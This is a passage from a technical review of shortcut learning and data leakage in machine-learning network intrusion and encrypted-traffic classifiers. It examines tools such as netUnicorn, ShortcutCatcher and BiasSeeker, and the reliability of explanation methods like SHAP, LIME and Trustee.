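| Without host identifiers | 79.65% | 93.65% | 88.07% | 88.00% |
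| Behaviour alone | 89.25% | 94.45% | 92.58% | 88.65% |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.86% | 99.42% | 99.28% | 99.57% |

The random split raised attack recall by up to 14 points, and Roy and Minu conclude that it substantially inflates performance. But macro-F1 barely changed for three of the feature sets and fell for the behaviour-only set, where precision dropped from 86.78% to 73.44%. Part of this may come from differences in the test sets' share of attacks, which affects precision and, when whole recordings go into a test set, depends on which recordings are chosen.

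Even in the stricter split, Roy and Minu divided the separate benign set 80/20 without holding out any recording from it, though they describe this split as free of leakage. Nearly a quarter of all the flows come from that set, so the models probably trained on flows closely related to many of the benign test flows.

Leakage between sessions varies greatly with how a dataset was made. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) examines the related task of classifying encrypted traffic. In one collection, a classifier given only the recording session's number had a macro-F1 of 0.983 under a random split and exactly zero when no session appeared in both the training and test data. AppScanner, an established classifier, fell from 0.996 to 0.640. In another collection, the main model scored 0.78 whether or not sessions were kept apart, but 0.59 when servers were kept apart. Researchers therefore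 need to know which property of a recording reveals the label before they choose what to hold out.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

Removing host identifiers lowered LightGBM's score by only 0.3 points, even though one machine had sent nearly all the attacks outside the spoofing class. This is possibly because other features carried the same information. The full feature set included the name a program sends when requesting a web page, and fingerprints of the software at each end. Because Martínez and colleagues used particular tools for particular attacks, these fields could identify the attacker almost as well as an address.

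The address may also have added little to the models' performance. Denial of service, scanning and database attacks make up 91% of the attack flows, and LightGBM detected over 99.9% of each from behaviour alone. An address could have helped detect beaconing, but beaconing accounts for only 1,611 flows and hardly affects a macro-F1 computed over only two classes.

Removing features and retraining avoids some problems of feature attribution because it needs no background sample. But as the test of YaTC without addresses showed, a retrained model can do well without a feature that the original relied on. Roy and Minu could have checked whether their original models relied on addresses by also running them on test data with the addresses changed.

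The 55 behaviour features can also contain artefacts. Roy and Minu describe the patterns of flooding, scanning and database attacks as genuine and invariant, but Martínez and colleagues kept the network layout, addresses and device roles the same in every session. A held-out recording therefore shows the same attacker on the same wired network, usually with the same tool. Roy and Minu acknowledge that they did not test detection across networks. Another attacker could send a flood more slowly or from many machines, and the 99.94% recall for denial of service does not measure how many of those flows LightGBM would catch.

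## Explanations combined with data from a second network

Roy and Minu used knowledge of the dataset to choose which features to remove, then tested the new models on the same laboratory network. With labelled traffic from a second network, researchers can also check whether a repair helps elsewhere. Two systems, netUnicorn and ShortcutCatcher, combine this check with an explanation of the model. netUnicorn makes it easier to record new training traffic in which a shortcut no longer works. ShortcutCatcher keeps the old traffic and deletes features from it, without needing an expert to choose them.

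### Recording new traffic to break a shortcut

*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes a cycle in which researchers train a detector, use explanations to look for a shortcut, change how they generate the training traffic so that the shortcut stops working, and start again. The netUnicorn software generates the traffic by running tasks, such as starting a web server or guessing passwords, on many machines at once. The researchers needed only 10 to 20 new lines of code to change how the traffic was generated between rounds.

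Their detectors had to recognise password guessing against a web server over encrypted connections. The attacking machines used a tool called Patator to try common passwords, while other machines logged in correctly. For training, the researchers recorded traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where more than 40 small computers around the campus acted as the server, the attackers and the users. For the test, they put the server in Microsoft's Azure cloud and spread the attackers and users across three cloud providers. Staging the same kind of attack on both networks removed one of the differences that make public datasets hard to compare.

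The study used four models trained on 84 flow features: a simple neural network, gradient boosting, a random forest, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data. In the first round, all four had an F1 of 1.0 on campus traffic and between 0.56 and 0.66 on cloud traffic.

The surrogate trees that Trustee extracted from the four models all split first on whether the IP TTL was at most 63. This split alone classified about 99% of the campus flows correctly. The campus network has a flat structure, so packets from nearly all ordinary users had the same IP TTL. In the cloud, users' packets had other values and the models flagged them as attacks, which explains why most of the errors were false alarms. LIME and SHAP also ranked the IP TTL first for each of the 100 flows that the researchers explained.

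For the second round, the researchers used a more varied mix of machines for both classes. The cloud scores rose only slightly, and the new trees began with a different feature, the TCP window in the server's first packet. The researchers expected this window to be only weakly linked to attacks, though a server under attack might accept less data. Because the models also did badly in the cloud, the researchers judged the window to be another shortcut.

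For the third round, they made Patator open a new connection for every password, which slowed the attack. They also increased the amount and variety of benign traffic.

| Model | Round 1, campus | Round 1, cloud | Round 2, campus | Round 2, cloud | Round 3, campus | Round 3, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
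| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| TabNet | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The third tree relied mainly on the sizes of the client's packets and how much packet sizes varied. These are reasonable clues, since repeated login attempts look alike. Its first rule isolated only about half of the attacks, so no single feature was enough to identify all the attacks anymore.

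### Did the explanations make the difference?

The third round raised F1 in the cloud by 17 to 32 points, but the researchers had changed the attack and the amount and variety of benign traffic together. The share of malicious flows in the training data also rose, from 12% to 40%. Any of these changes could have raised F1, whether or not it broke the window shortcut. It is also unclear whether the attackers in the cloud test switched to the new version of Patator, which would have changed the test.

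Beltiukov and colleagues compared recording new data with deleting the suspicious feature, which takes less work. They conclude that deletion performs poorly, but they compare the result of one deletion with the result of both new rounds of recording. Comparing the two methods after each explanation gives more mixed results.

| Repair | Simple neural network | Gradient boosting | Random forest | TabNet |
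|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the IP TTL from round 1 data | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Record round 2 data | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Delete the TCP window from round 2 data | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Record round 3 data | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

After the first explanation, deleting the feature worked better than using new data for three of the four models. After the second, using new data worked better for all four, but the advantage was small for the neural networks and very large for the two tree ensembles. The comparison does not include a model with both features deleted.

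The researchers also collected more traffic under the original plan, without using explanations. The second attempt gave F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.82, and every model scored higher than it did with the targeted data of round 2. The first explanation correctly identified a shortcut, but the recording plan based on it worked no better than recording more of the same traffic, so the evidence for the full cycle comes from round 3.

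By then the cloud was no longer an unseen network. The researchers had concluded that the TCP window was a shortcut partly because the scores there were poor, and they stopped recording new rounds once the scores were good. A fair final test would have needed a third network that they had not used to make these decisions.

When attackers on the campus network used a new tool, Hydra, instead of Patator, average F1 fell to 0.84 because the models missed more attacks. Training on equal amounts of traffic from both tools raised it to 0.93. The third-round models had therefore learned something specific to Patator, even though their trees contained no obvious shortcut. Beltiukov and colleagues acknowledge that other biases may remain and that the cycle depends on an expert's judgement.

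How researchers use netUnicorn also matters. In another demonstration, the team combined staged attacks with ordinary traffic recorded at the campus border, which has the same flaw as combining sandbox malware with company traffic. They used this example to show how little code the collection took but did not report a detector's accuracy on the data.

### Letting a second dataset choose the features to delete

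*ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expert's judgement with a search. It tests this search on models that identify the type of service, the phone app or the website behind encrypted traffic, but not on malware or attacks. The method could work for a malware detector, but its scores do not show how well.

ShortcutCatcher needs a large training set, a small labelled verification set from another time or network, and a check set for the final test.

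1. Train a model on the training set.
2. Rank the features by how much the model relies on them.
3. Take the top k features, where k is normally 5. Delete each one in turn, retrain the model without it, and measure accuracy on the verification set.
4. Permanently delete the feature whose removal gave the highest accuracy, even if every removal lowered it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no features remain, and keep the version with the highest verification accuracy.
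6. Test this version on the check set.

ShortcutCatcher starts with the features that the model uses most and removes those that push it toward wrong predictions on the verification set. Ordinary feature selection, by contrast, often removes features that the model doesn't use.

With d features, the search trains about k × d models, whereas trying every subset would mean training 2ᵈ. On one dataset, the search ran 86 rounds of deletion and took about two and a half hours.

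### Scores on a simulated network

The researchers used four public datasets. VPN covers six types of service, such as chat and video streaming. App-Time has traffic from 27 Android apps, part of it recorded a month after the rest. App-Ver has traffic from different versions of 25 apps, and TLS-120 has traffic from visits to 120 websites. For each class, they trained on the earliest traffic and used later traffic for verification and checking.

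They had no recordings of the same tasks from a second network, so they simulated one. In the verification and check sets, they replaced each IP address with a random one, using the same replacement wherever the address occurred. They also shifted the TCP timestamps by a random amount for each flow. These timestamps are clock readings that computers attach to packets to measure delays. They then recalculated the checksums, which depend on the other fields.

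The table gives a random forest's macro-F1 in percent. The first score column is for held-out traffic from the training set, and the others are for the check set.

| Dataset | Training set | Simulated network, before repair | Simulated network, after repair | Later traffic without rewriting, before repair | Later traffic without rewriting, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 | 22.7 | 40.1 |
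| App-Time | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| App-Ver | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| TLS-120 | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

On VPN, the repair more than tripled the score and recovered about 59% of what the model had lost. But the score started very low, and random guessing would score about 17% if the six services were equally common. The VPN figures are also imprecise because the check set had only 240 flows. On App-Time, the repair recovered only 19% of what the model had lost.

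The repair made little difference to later traffic that had not been rewritten, except on VPN, so most of the damage it repaired on the other three datasets came from the simulation. Zhao and colleagues write that the repaired App-Time score of 26.5% shows the true difficulty of the task. That is true only if moving to a real second network would make the old addresses useless. A phone that joins a different network gets a new address, but its apps still contact their developers' servers, some of which keep the same addresses. The simulation changed the servers' addresses as well as the phones', so it may have removed information that would still have been useful.

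### Checksums that identified a flow

ShortcutCatcher also found a previously unreported fault in the two app datasets. A TCP checksum is a number that the sender calculates from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect damage. Many operating systems leave this calculation to the network card, so a program recording traffic on the sending computer captures the packet before the card has filled in the correct number.

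In the app datasets, this gave all the packets in a flow the same checksum, so the checksum identified the flow instead of checking each packet's contents.

A flow's identification number should not help a model classify a new flow. The researchers explain that it helped here because the dataset's makers had recorded one app after another, so the numbers and timestamps fell into different ranges for different apps. Checksums may also have helped, because operating systems often fill the checksum field provisionally with a number based on the two computers' addresses, so flows to the same server could have similar checksums. If so, deleting the addresses would still leave some information about them in the checksums.

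On App-Time, ShortcutCatcher deleted two parts of the destination address and then a checksum. In the simulation, the researchers changed the addresses and recalculated the checksums, which replaced the faulty values with correct ones. The shortcut then stopped working on the verification set, which made it easy to find. The researchers had not set out to test for this fault, but without the recalculation the checksums might have looked like useful features.

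### Shortcuts that the simulation would miss

The researchers acknowledge that the simulation is partly circular, since they had to know which fields might be shortcuts before they could rewrite them. For example, they did not rewrite the IP TTL. If all the traffic of one class came from farther away in every recording, the IP TTL would work as well on the verification set as in training, and ShortcutCatcher would not delete it. nPrintML and the first round of netUnicorn models relied on this shortcut. The simulation also left the gaps between packets and the TCP window unchanged, though both would change on a real second network.

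The check set is a weak test for a similar reason. It contains different flows from the verification set, so it can reveal a choice of features that worked only by luck on a few flows. But the researchers rewrote both sets in the same way, so the check set cannot show whether those features would work on another network. Zhao and colleagues suggest using several verification sets from different possible deployments.

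An operator would also need labels from the new network. In the study, 100 to 250 labelled flows could be enough for the 25 classes of App-Ver, but results with 100 flows varied a lot depending on the flows chosen. The operator could instead use these labels as extra training data, but the study does not compare the two uses. Retraining this way helped some of the small industrial detectors discussed earlier but not others.

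### Why deleting one feature may not be enough

If two features contain the same artefact, deleting only one changes little, because the model can use the other. ShortcutCatcher can still remove both, since it continues after a deletion that doesn't help. But when no single deletion clearly helps, the choice of which feature to delete next depends on small chance differences, and the search may discard a useful one.

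In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained attack detectors on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on CIC-IDS-2018, both in the same NetFlow format. After removing ports, they removed three groups of suspicious features in stages.

| Features removed | F1 on the training network | F1 on the second network |
|---|---|---|
| IP TTL | 0.9972 | 0.0488 |
| IP TTL and packet lengths | 0.9972 | 0.0282 |
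| IP TTL, packet lengths, server TCP flags and TCP windows | 0.9966 | 0.8116 |

The detector's score on the training network was almost the same throughout, so it couldn't be used to predict which version would transfer. On the second network, the detector performed badly at first, slightly worse after packet lengths were removed, and far better after three more features were removed. Someone who stopped after removing packet lengths would have concluded that removing features didn't help.

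Atif and Ali infer, plausibly, that many features share the misleading information, but they did not try removing the TCP flags and windows alone, which might have been enough. They also used the second network both to choose the final feature set and to report results, so the score might be lower on a third network. The repaired detector still missed 13% of attacks. If the classes were equally common, as in their other tests, its F1 implies that it also flagged about 27% of benign flows.

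ShortcutCatcher's results also depend on k. With k = 1, it has to delete the highest-ranked feature even if that feature is useful, and macro-F1 on App-Time did not improve. With k = 3, App-Time's macro-F1 reached 30.9%, but with k = 5 and k = 7 it was only 26.5% and 25.6%. Considering more features makes each choice better for the verification set but can lead to a worse final combination. The results also depend on the type of model. On VPN, a simple neural network scored 21.2% before the repair and 21.1% after it.

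Making a feature less precise instead of deleting it has similar problems. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* concludes that sorting ports into broad categories did not remove the shortcut, because the models then relied on the categories.

### Looking for shortcuts without a classifier

A search that starts from a model's most important features can miss a shortcut that the model does not use but another might. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid this by examining the data instead of a model. Their method, BiasSeeker, measures how closely each packet field is associated with the label. They applied it to 19 public datasets of malware, VPN and app traffic.

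The measure is adjusted mutual information. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is how much knowing field X reduces uncertainty about label Y. The adjusted version is

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is, and E[I] is the mutual information that would remain on average after randomly shuffling the labels. The subtraction is important for fields with many values. A serial number that is different for every packet determines the label of every packet in the dataset, but it would do so after shuffling as well, so its AMI is about 0.

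In the hypothetical recording where distance and malware behaviour agree on every flow, both features have an AMI of 1, so the measure finds the artefact but cannot distinguish it from the behaviour. An expert has to do that, working from a list that BiasSeeker has shortened. Wang and colleagues sort suspicious fields into three groups: identifiers such as addresses, ports and server names; counters such as sequence numbers and timestamps, whose starting values depend on the machine or connection; and fields such as the IP TTL, checksum and TCP window, which have little to do with the task.

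For malware, the fields most closely associated with the label included the destination's hardware address and the TCP window. A hardware address identifies a network card on the local network, so its association with the label is almost certainly an artefact of the recording. AMI also fell most on the malware datasets when the researchers replaced absolute timestamps with time differences, which suggests that the recording date had helped separate the classes, as it did in the IoT data.

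To check the TCP window, they compared the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two connections, which is zero for identical distributions, was 2.36 for the window and 0.05 for packet length. Because the traffic was recorded under different conditions, this comparison could reveal a change that ShortcutCatcher's rewriting could not. It shows that the window depends on the connection, but not how much worse a classifier would perform by using it.

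BiasSeeker can miss shortcuts too. Fields used in combination need not individually share any information with the label, although Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must. Suppose a flow is malicious exactly when two yes-or-no fields differ, and each field is "yes" in half the flows of each class. Each field then has an AMI of 0, although the two together determine the label. Fields with many values can also rank too low. An address with 1,024 equally common values, each found in only one of two equally common classes, would have an AMI of only about 0.1 in a large dataset.

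The researchers tested two classifiers with the suspicious fields masked. On a ransomware dataset with ten classes, NetMamba's accuracy fell from 39.1% to 28.7% without addresses and ports. On USTC-TFC, its accuracy rose slightly, from 98.0% to 98.4%, without TCP timestamps. These tests used random splits, so they can't show whether masking a field would help on another network, although the paper lists better transfer among its results.

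### Pretrained models and hidden flow identifiers

Some recent traffic models learn first from large amounts of unlabelled traffic, for example by filling in missing bytes, and then from a smaller labelled dataset. This pretraining might reduce reliance on shortcuts, because the model has already learned general patterns in network traffic.

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested five published models of this kind, including YaTC, NetMamba and ET-BERT. One task was to identify which of 120 websites a single packet came from. Earlier studies of packet classification had split packets at random, so packets from the same flow could appear in both the training and test sets.

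This split lets a model recognise the flow instead of the website. Each side of a TCP connection picks a random starting number and counts up from it as it sends data. All the packets in a flow therefore have similar sequence and acknowledgement numbers, and the pair identifies the flow almost uniquely. TCP timestamps also help identify the flow.

| Test of ET-BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
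| Same split, with the hidden identifiers randomised in the test data only | 19.5% |
| Same split, with the identifiers removed from training and test data | 52.2% |
| Random split, with no pretraining | 97.1% |
| Whole flows kept in either training or test data | 28.0% |

The second row shows that the original model relied on these identifiers. The third shows that a retrained model could use other clues. That model still did much better than the one in the last row, so other fields probably identified the flow too. Pretraining made almost no difference under the random split, which suggests that the model learned the shortcut from the labelled data.

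When no flow was split between the training and test data, the five published models were between 28.0% and 43.7% accurate. A random forest using selected header fields had a macro-F1 of 78.0%, about twice that of the best published model. Its macro-F1 fell to 39.4% without IP addresses, so it would probably also do badly if the websites' addresses changed.

*ProtoTab* (2026) cites reassessments in which controlling for identifying fields and leakage between packets lowered the accuracy of representative models by more than 20 points. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) tested four pretrained models on five datasets and found that they depended on packet contents and that the features that affected them were inconsistent. Addressing the problems it identified raised F1 by up to 0.35 without changing the models' architecture.

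The malware task in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* looked much easier. On USTC-TFC, all five published models separated malicious from benign packets with at least 97.6% accuracy, even when no flow was split between training and test data and the pretrained part of each model was frozen. Zhao and colleagues treated the task as simple and left it out of their later tests. But the malicious traffic came from malware run in a controlled environment, and splitting by flow can still put traffic from the same machine in both training and test data. When Yu and colleagues split the same dataset by machine, YaTC's score fell sharply.

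## When explanation methods disagree about the same detector

Most of the audits described so far began with SHAP values or a surrogate tree. Such an explanation can mislead an auditor in three ways. It can be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes the detector. The auditor can misread a faithful explanation. Or the explanation can describe the detector correctly on the flows the auditor chose but incorrectly on others.

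Researchers often check explanations by comparing two explanation methods on the same detector. If the methods disagree, the comparison does not show why, and both can be wrong even when they agree.

### Trustee and SHAP on deep detectors

In *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) applied Trustee and SHAP to four detectors that use autoencoders: Kitsune, HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD. HorusEye replaces Kitsune's many small autoencoders with a single lightweight one. ENIDrift turns each packet into 200 numbers that have no individual meaning. HELAD adds a neural network with memory to catch attacks that continue over time. The main tests used the Mirai recording.

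The comparison of Trustee and SHAP used three root-to-leaf paths through Trustee's tree and SHAP values for packets that follow each path. The agreement score is the share of a path's features that are also among SHAP's top features, averaged over the three paths.

| Detector | Fidelity of the full tree (R²) | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.167 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | 0.381 |
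| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0 |
| HELAD | 0 | Not measured, because SHAP needed too much memory and time |

Kumar and Thing concluded that the explanation methods conflict for Kitsune and ENIDrift and agree for HorusEye. But the agreement for HorusEye means little, because its tree had a negative R², which means it predicted the detector's scores worse than their average would. SHAP therefore partly matched a tree that does not describe HorusEye. Kitsune's published agreement score of 0.167 may also be wrong. Its three paths scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.367 and would put Kitsune almost level with HorusEye.

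The tree for ENIDrift had only two splits, so each path contained at most two features. SHAP's results for ENIDrift were also unstable. Across three runs, the lists of the top ten features shared only about one feature on average, compared with nine for Kitsune.

SHAP and Trustee disagree about Kitsune partly because the agreement score treats closely related packet counts as different features. SHAP's top three features were all packet counts, either from one sender or between two addresses. Trustee's top three were another packet count and two correlations between packet sizes in the two directions. Both methods therefore pointed to traffic volume, as Jacobs and colleagues had found.

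Trustee also gave different results in the two studies. On the same recording, Jacobs and colleagues reached an R² of 0.94 with two splits, while Kumar and Thing needed 133,377 nodes to reach 0.786. Their pruned tree first tests whether a correlation coefficient is at most 147,439, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Either the calculation was faulty or the feature had the wrong label, and a wrong label could have lowered the agreement score.

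Better fidelity would not have settled which method was right. The VPN classifier's surrogate tree had perfect fidelity, yet the classifier kept its F1 score even after researchers replaced every byte the tree used.

### A UDP flow with TCP flags

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examines one possible cause of unfaithful explanations. UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP, has no SYN, FIN or reset flags, so a UDP flow's counts of these flags are all zero. When standard LIME explains the score of such a flow, it adds random noise to the features, so some of its altered copies are UDP flows with SYN flags. SHAP can create the same kind of record by keeping the flow's protocol and taking the flag counts from a TCP flow in the background sample.

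The detector wasn't trained to score impossible records, such as UDP flows with many SYN flags. If it happens to give them a score of 0.9, SHAP may attribute a real UDP flow's low score to its lack of SYN flags, even though no UDP flow has them.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues use rules to define a valid set of records. For example, a duration can't be negative, the longest packet can't be shorter than the average one, and TCP flags must be zero in any flow that doesn't use TCP.

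They then prove that if an explanation method queries only valid records, two detectors that give the same answers to all valid queries get the same explanation. This assumes that the method explains the same flow and uses the same random numbers for both. The first query is then identical, so both detectors give the same answer, which makes the next query identical too, and so on until the method finishes. If the method could also query invalid records, a single answer about one of them could make the two explanations differ.

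Two detectors give "the same answers" only if they match on everything the explanation method uses. Integrated gradients uses slopes, and equal scores do not guarantee equal slopes. Suppose one detector adds the number of SYN flags to its score for UDP flows, and an otherwise identical detector ignores it. They agree on all real UDP traffic because that number is always zero, but their slopes with respect to it are 1 and 0.

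The theorem guarantees only that the explanations match, so they can still fail to reveal a shortcut. In the hypothetical recording where distance and malware behaviour agree on every flow, the detectors with w = 0.8 and w = 0.2 score each flow identically. If an explanation method could query only combinations found in that recording, then by the theorem it would explain both detectors identically, and it could not show that one relies mainly on distance. The two detectors would give different scores to a flow from a nearby infected machine. Such a flow breaks no protocol rule, although the training network never produced one.

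Protocol rules are loose enough to help an auditor find shortcuts, but they also allow some unrealistic queries to the detector. For example, a six-hour DNS lookup may obey all the rules, even though an office network might never carry one. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between records that obey the rules, records that are plausible on a particular network, and records that real packets could produce. Their experiments enforce only the rules, and only in some of the methods they tested.

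### Repeated explanations on four datasets

The study tested standard and "protocol-aware" versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares a neural network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. The detectors were a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost.

Protocol-aware LIME draws a protocol at random, takes values such as flags from training flows with that protocol, adds noise to the continuous features and repairs any remaining violations. To measure repeatability, the researchers ran LIME several times and compared the lists of top features, dividing the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The table gives the range of this ratio across the three detectors.

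| Dataset | Standard LIME | Protocol-aware LIME |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.15–0.23 | 0.52–0.74 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.45–0.67 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.43–0.69 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.39–0.86 |

In the six settings where standard LIME repeated its top features perfectly, the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575 for repeatability. El-Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the protocol-aware version reveals variability that standard LIME does not. In the other six settings, though, the protocol-aware version was more repeatable, averaging 0.58 against standard LIME's 0.31.

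Protocol-aware LIME did about equally well in both groups. The unusual result is standard LIME's perfect score for three different detectors on two datasets. A fixed random seed would produce this score by making every run identical, but the researchers do not report their seeds. Even a perfect score does not show that the explanations are correct, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

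The comparison also cannot show that impossible records caused the difference, because protocol-aware LIME changes the sampling and the repair together. The researchers did not measure how many of standard LIME's altered copies broke a rule. The new sampling may cause problems of its own, because it draws protocols from the whole training set. If most training flows use TCP, most altered copies of a UDP flow will also use TCP. These copies are valid, but they may be a poor guide to how the detector treats UDP.

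Another test replaced top-ranked features with their average values and checked whether larger attributions went with larger drops in the score. For the neural network, the average correlation was 0.28 with standard LIME and −0.07 with the protocol-aware version. For the random forest, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.49, respectively. Like the methods it evaluates, the test can create impossible flows, such as one that is 80% TCP and 20% UDP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and extend their theorem to such tests.

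With the neural network, the standard version of SHAP had the best average result on this test across the four datasets, followed by integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) used a similar test on 2,000 alerts from another neural network, where DeepLIFT beat SHAP, which beat integrated gradients. So an auditor can't assume the best method in one study will also be best for another detector.

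### Why LIME and SHAP can rank features differently

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also compared feature rankings across 66 pairs of configurations, where each configuration combined a detector with an explanation method. The mean rank correlation ranged from 0.256 to 0.309 across the four datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Many of these pairs involved different detectors, which may rely on different features, so the low correlations cannot be attributed entirely to the explanation methods.

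One comparison varied only the explanation method. LIME and SHAP rankings for the same neural network on NSL-KDD were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.137.

LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same detector without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes as a feature changes, while SHAP compares the flow with a background sample. Consider the hypothetical detector f = 0.8A + 0.2B on the second network, where A is always 0. If LIME's altered copies include both values of A, its coefficients are about 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With that network's own traffic as background, SHAP gives the malicious flow 0 for A and 0.1 for B. LIME therefore ranks A first and SHAP ranks B first, and an analyst who reads each ranking as a list of what the detector relies on will wrongly conclude that one method is broken.

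Agreement between explanation methods is as hard to interpret as disagreement. The protocol-aware versions agreed with one another more than the standard versions did, with a mean correlation of 0.366 compared with 0.217. This is partly because protocol-aware integrated gradients and DeepLIFT explained the same neural network and chose their reference flow by the same rule. The correlation between these two exceeded 0.9 on three of the datasets, but a bad choice of reference would distort both explanations.

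### A zero attribution for a feature that matters

Some failures would remain even if every query were valid. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Their attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline, and if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

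For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, provably no way of reading these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether a small change in a feature would change the score.

For example, suppose a detector uses only the IP TTL and gives a score of 1 at a TTL of 62, 0.5 at 63 and 0 at 64. Half the background flows have a TTL of 62 and half have 64, so the average score is 0.5. A flow with a TTL of 63 also scores 0.5, so SHAP gives the TTL an attribution of zero, even though moving it by one in either direction changes the score by 0.5.

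The theorem concerns the worst case among all models of a given flexibility, so it does not mean that SHAP is usually no better than guessing. The earlier examples work because linear detectors are so simple. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature directly and running the model many times. Nadeem and colleagues did a small version of this when they moved one flow's start time by four weeks.

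Changing feature values directly can also create impossible records. An analyst can usually change the IP TTL alone without breaking a protocol rule, but changing a flow from TCP to UDP also requires clearing its TCP flags.

### Shortcuts that the auditor does not suspect

In all these examples the analyst already knows which feature to worry about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the analyst does not. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs after adding an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class. They then added the signal to images that the classifier had put in other classes, and counted the classifier as relying on the signal if more than 85% of those images switched to the signal's class.

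Attributions highlighted the tag when the researchers explained images that contained it. For images without the tag, the attributions gave no clear warning. The methods could not reliably reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. Attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for classifiers that did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives median ratings for a classifier that relied on an artificial signal.

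| Explanation shown | People not told about possible signals | People told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attributions | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but the only people who rejected the classifier were those who knew about the possible signals and saw concept scores. Concept scores measure how strongly a model responds to an idea the user supplies, such as stripes, so they are most useful to someone who already has a suspicion.

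Explaining an image without the tag can miss the shortcut, and so can explaining a flow from a network where a local artefact is absent. In other respects the result, which Adebayo and colleagues limit to images, may be too pessimistic for traffic detectors. Flow features have names, so an auditor who sees "IP TTL" at the top of a list has more to go on than someone looking for a faint blur, but still has to know why the IP TTL is suspicious. Faulty checksums in two app datasets went unreported until ShortcutCatcher deleted one as a harmful feature.

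Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain the information needed to tell whether a classifier relies on an artificial signal, even if people cannot see it. For each signal, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another model to distinguish the two groups using only their explanations, and tested it on classifiers it had not seen. With explanations from integrated gradients, this model was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and at least 98% of the time on another, compared with 50% for guessing on either set. On the second set, it did almost as well with images that did not contain the signal.

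They also criticised the measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. On one measure of similarity between explanations, ideal attributions scored 0.991 and random noise scored 0.996, so it could not be used to distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

This is a good objection to the measures, but it does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues needed dozens of classifiers that they knew relied on a particular signal. An auditor would already have to suspect the IP TTL to train similar classifiers for it.

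### Correct explanations that mislead

Even an accurate attribution describes only one input, and people tend to generalise from it. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48. A reader might infer that words with an even more positive meaning would have values at least as high, but only 3.1% of them did. To be right about 90% of the time, the rule would have to allow any value from −0.01 to 1, a range so wide that the reader would learn almost nothing about the model.

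An analyst who sees a high SHAP value for flow duration in one botnet alert could make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues propose stating the inferred rule precisely and measuring how often it holds on other inputs.

Readers can also mistake a sensible-looking explanation for a correct one. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (Alquliti, Karafili and Kang, 2025) compares the top SHAP features of three detectors trained on CIC-IDS-2017 with the features that security knowledge suggests for each attack. It uses MITRE ATT&CK and D3FEND, public catalogues of attack and defence techniques, to list the expected features. Precision is the share of top features that are on the expected list, and recall is the share of the expected list that appears among the top features.

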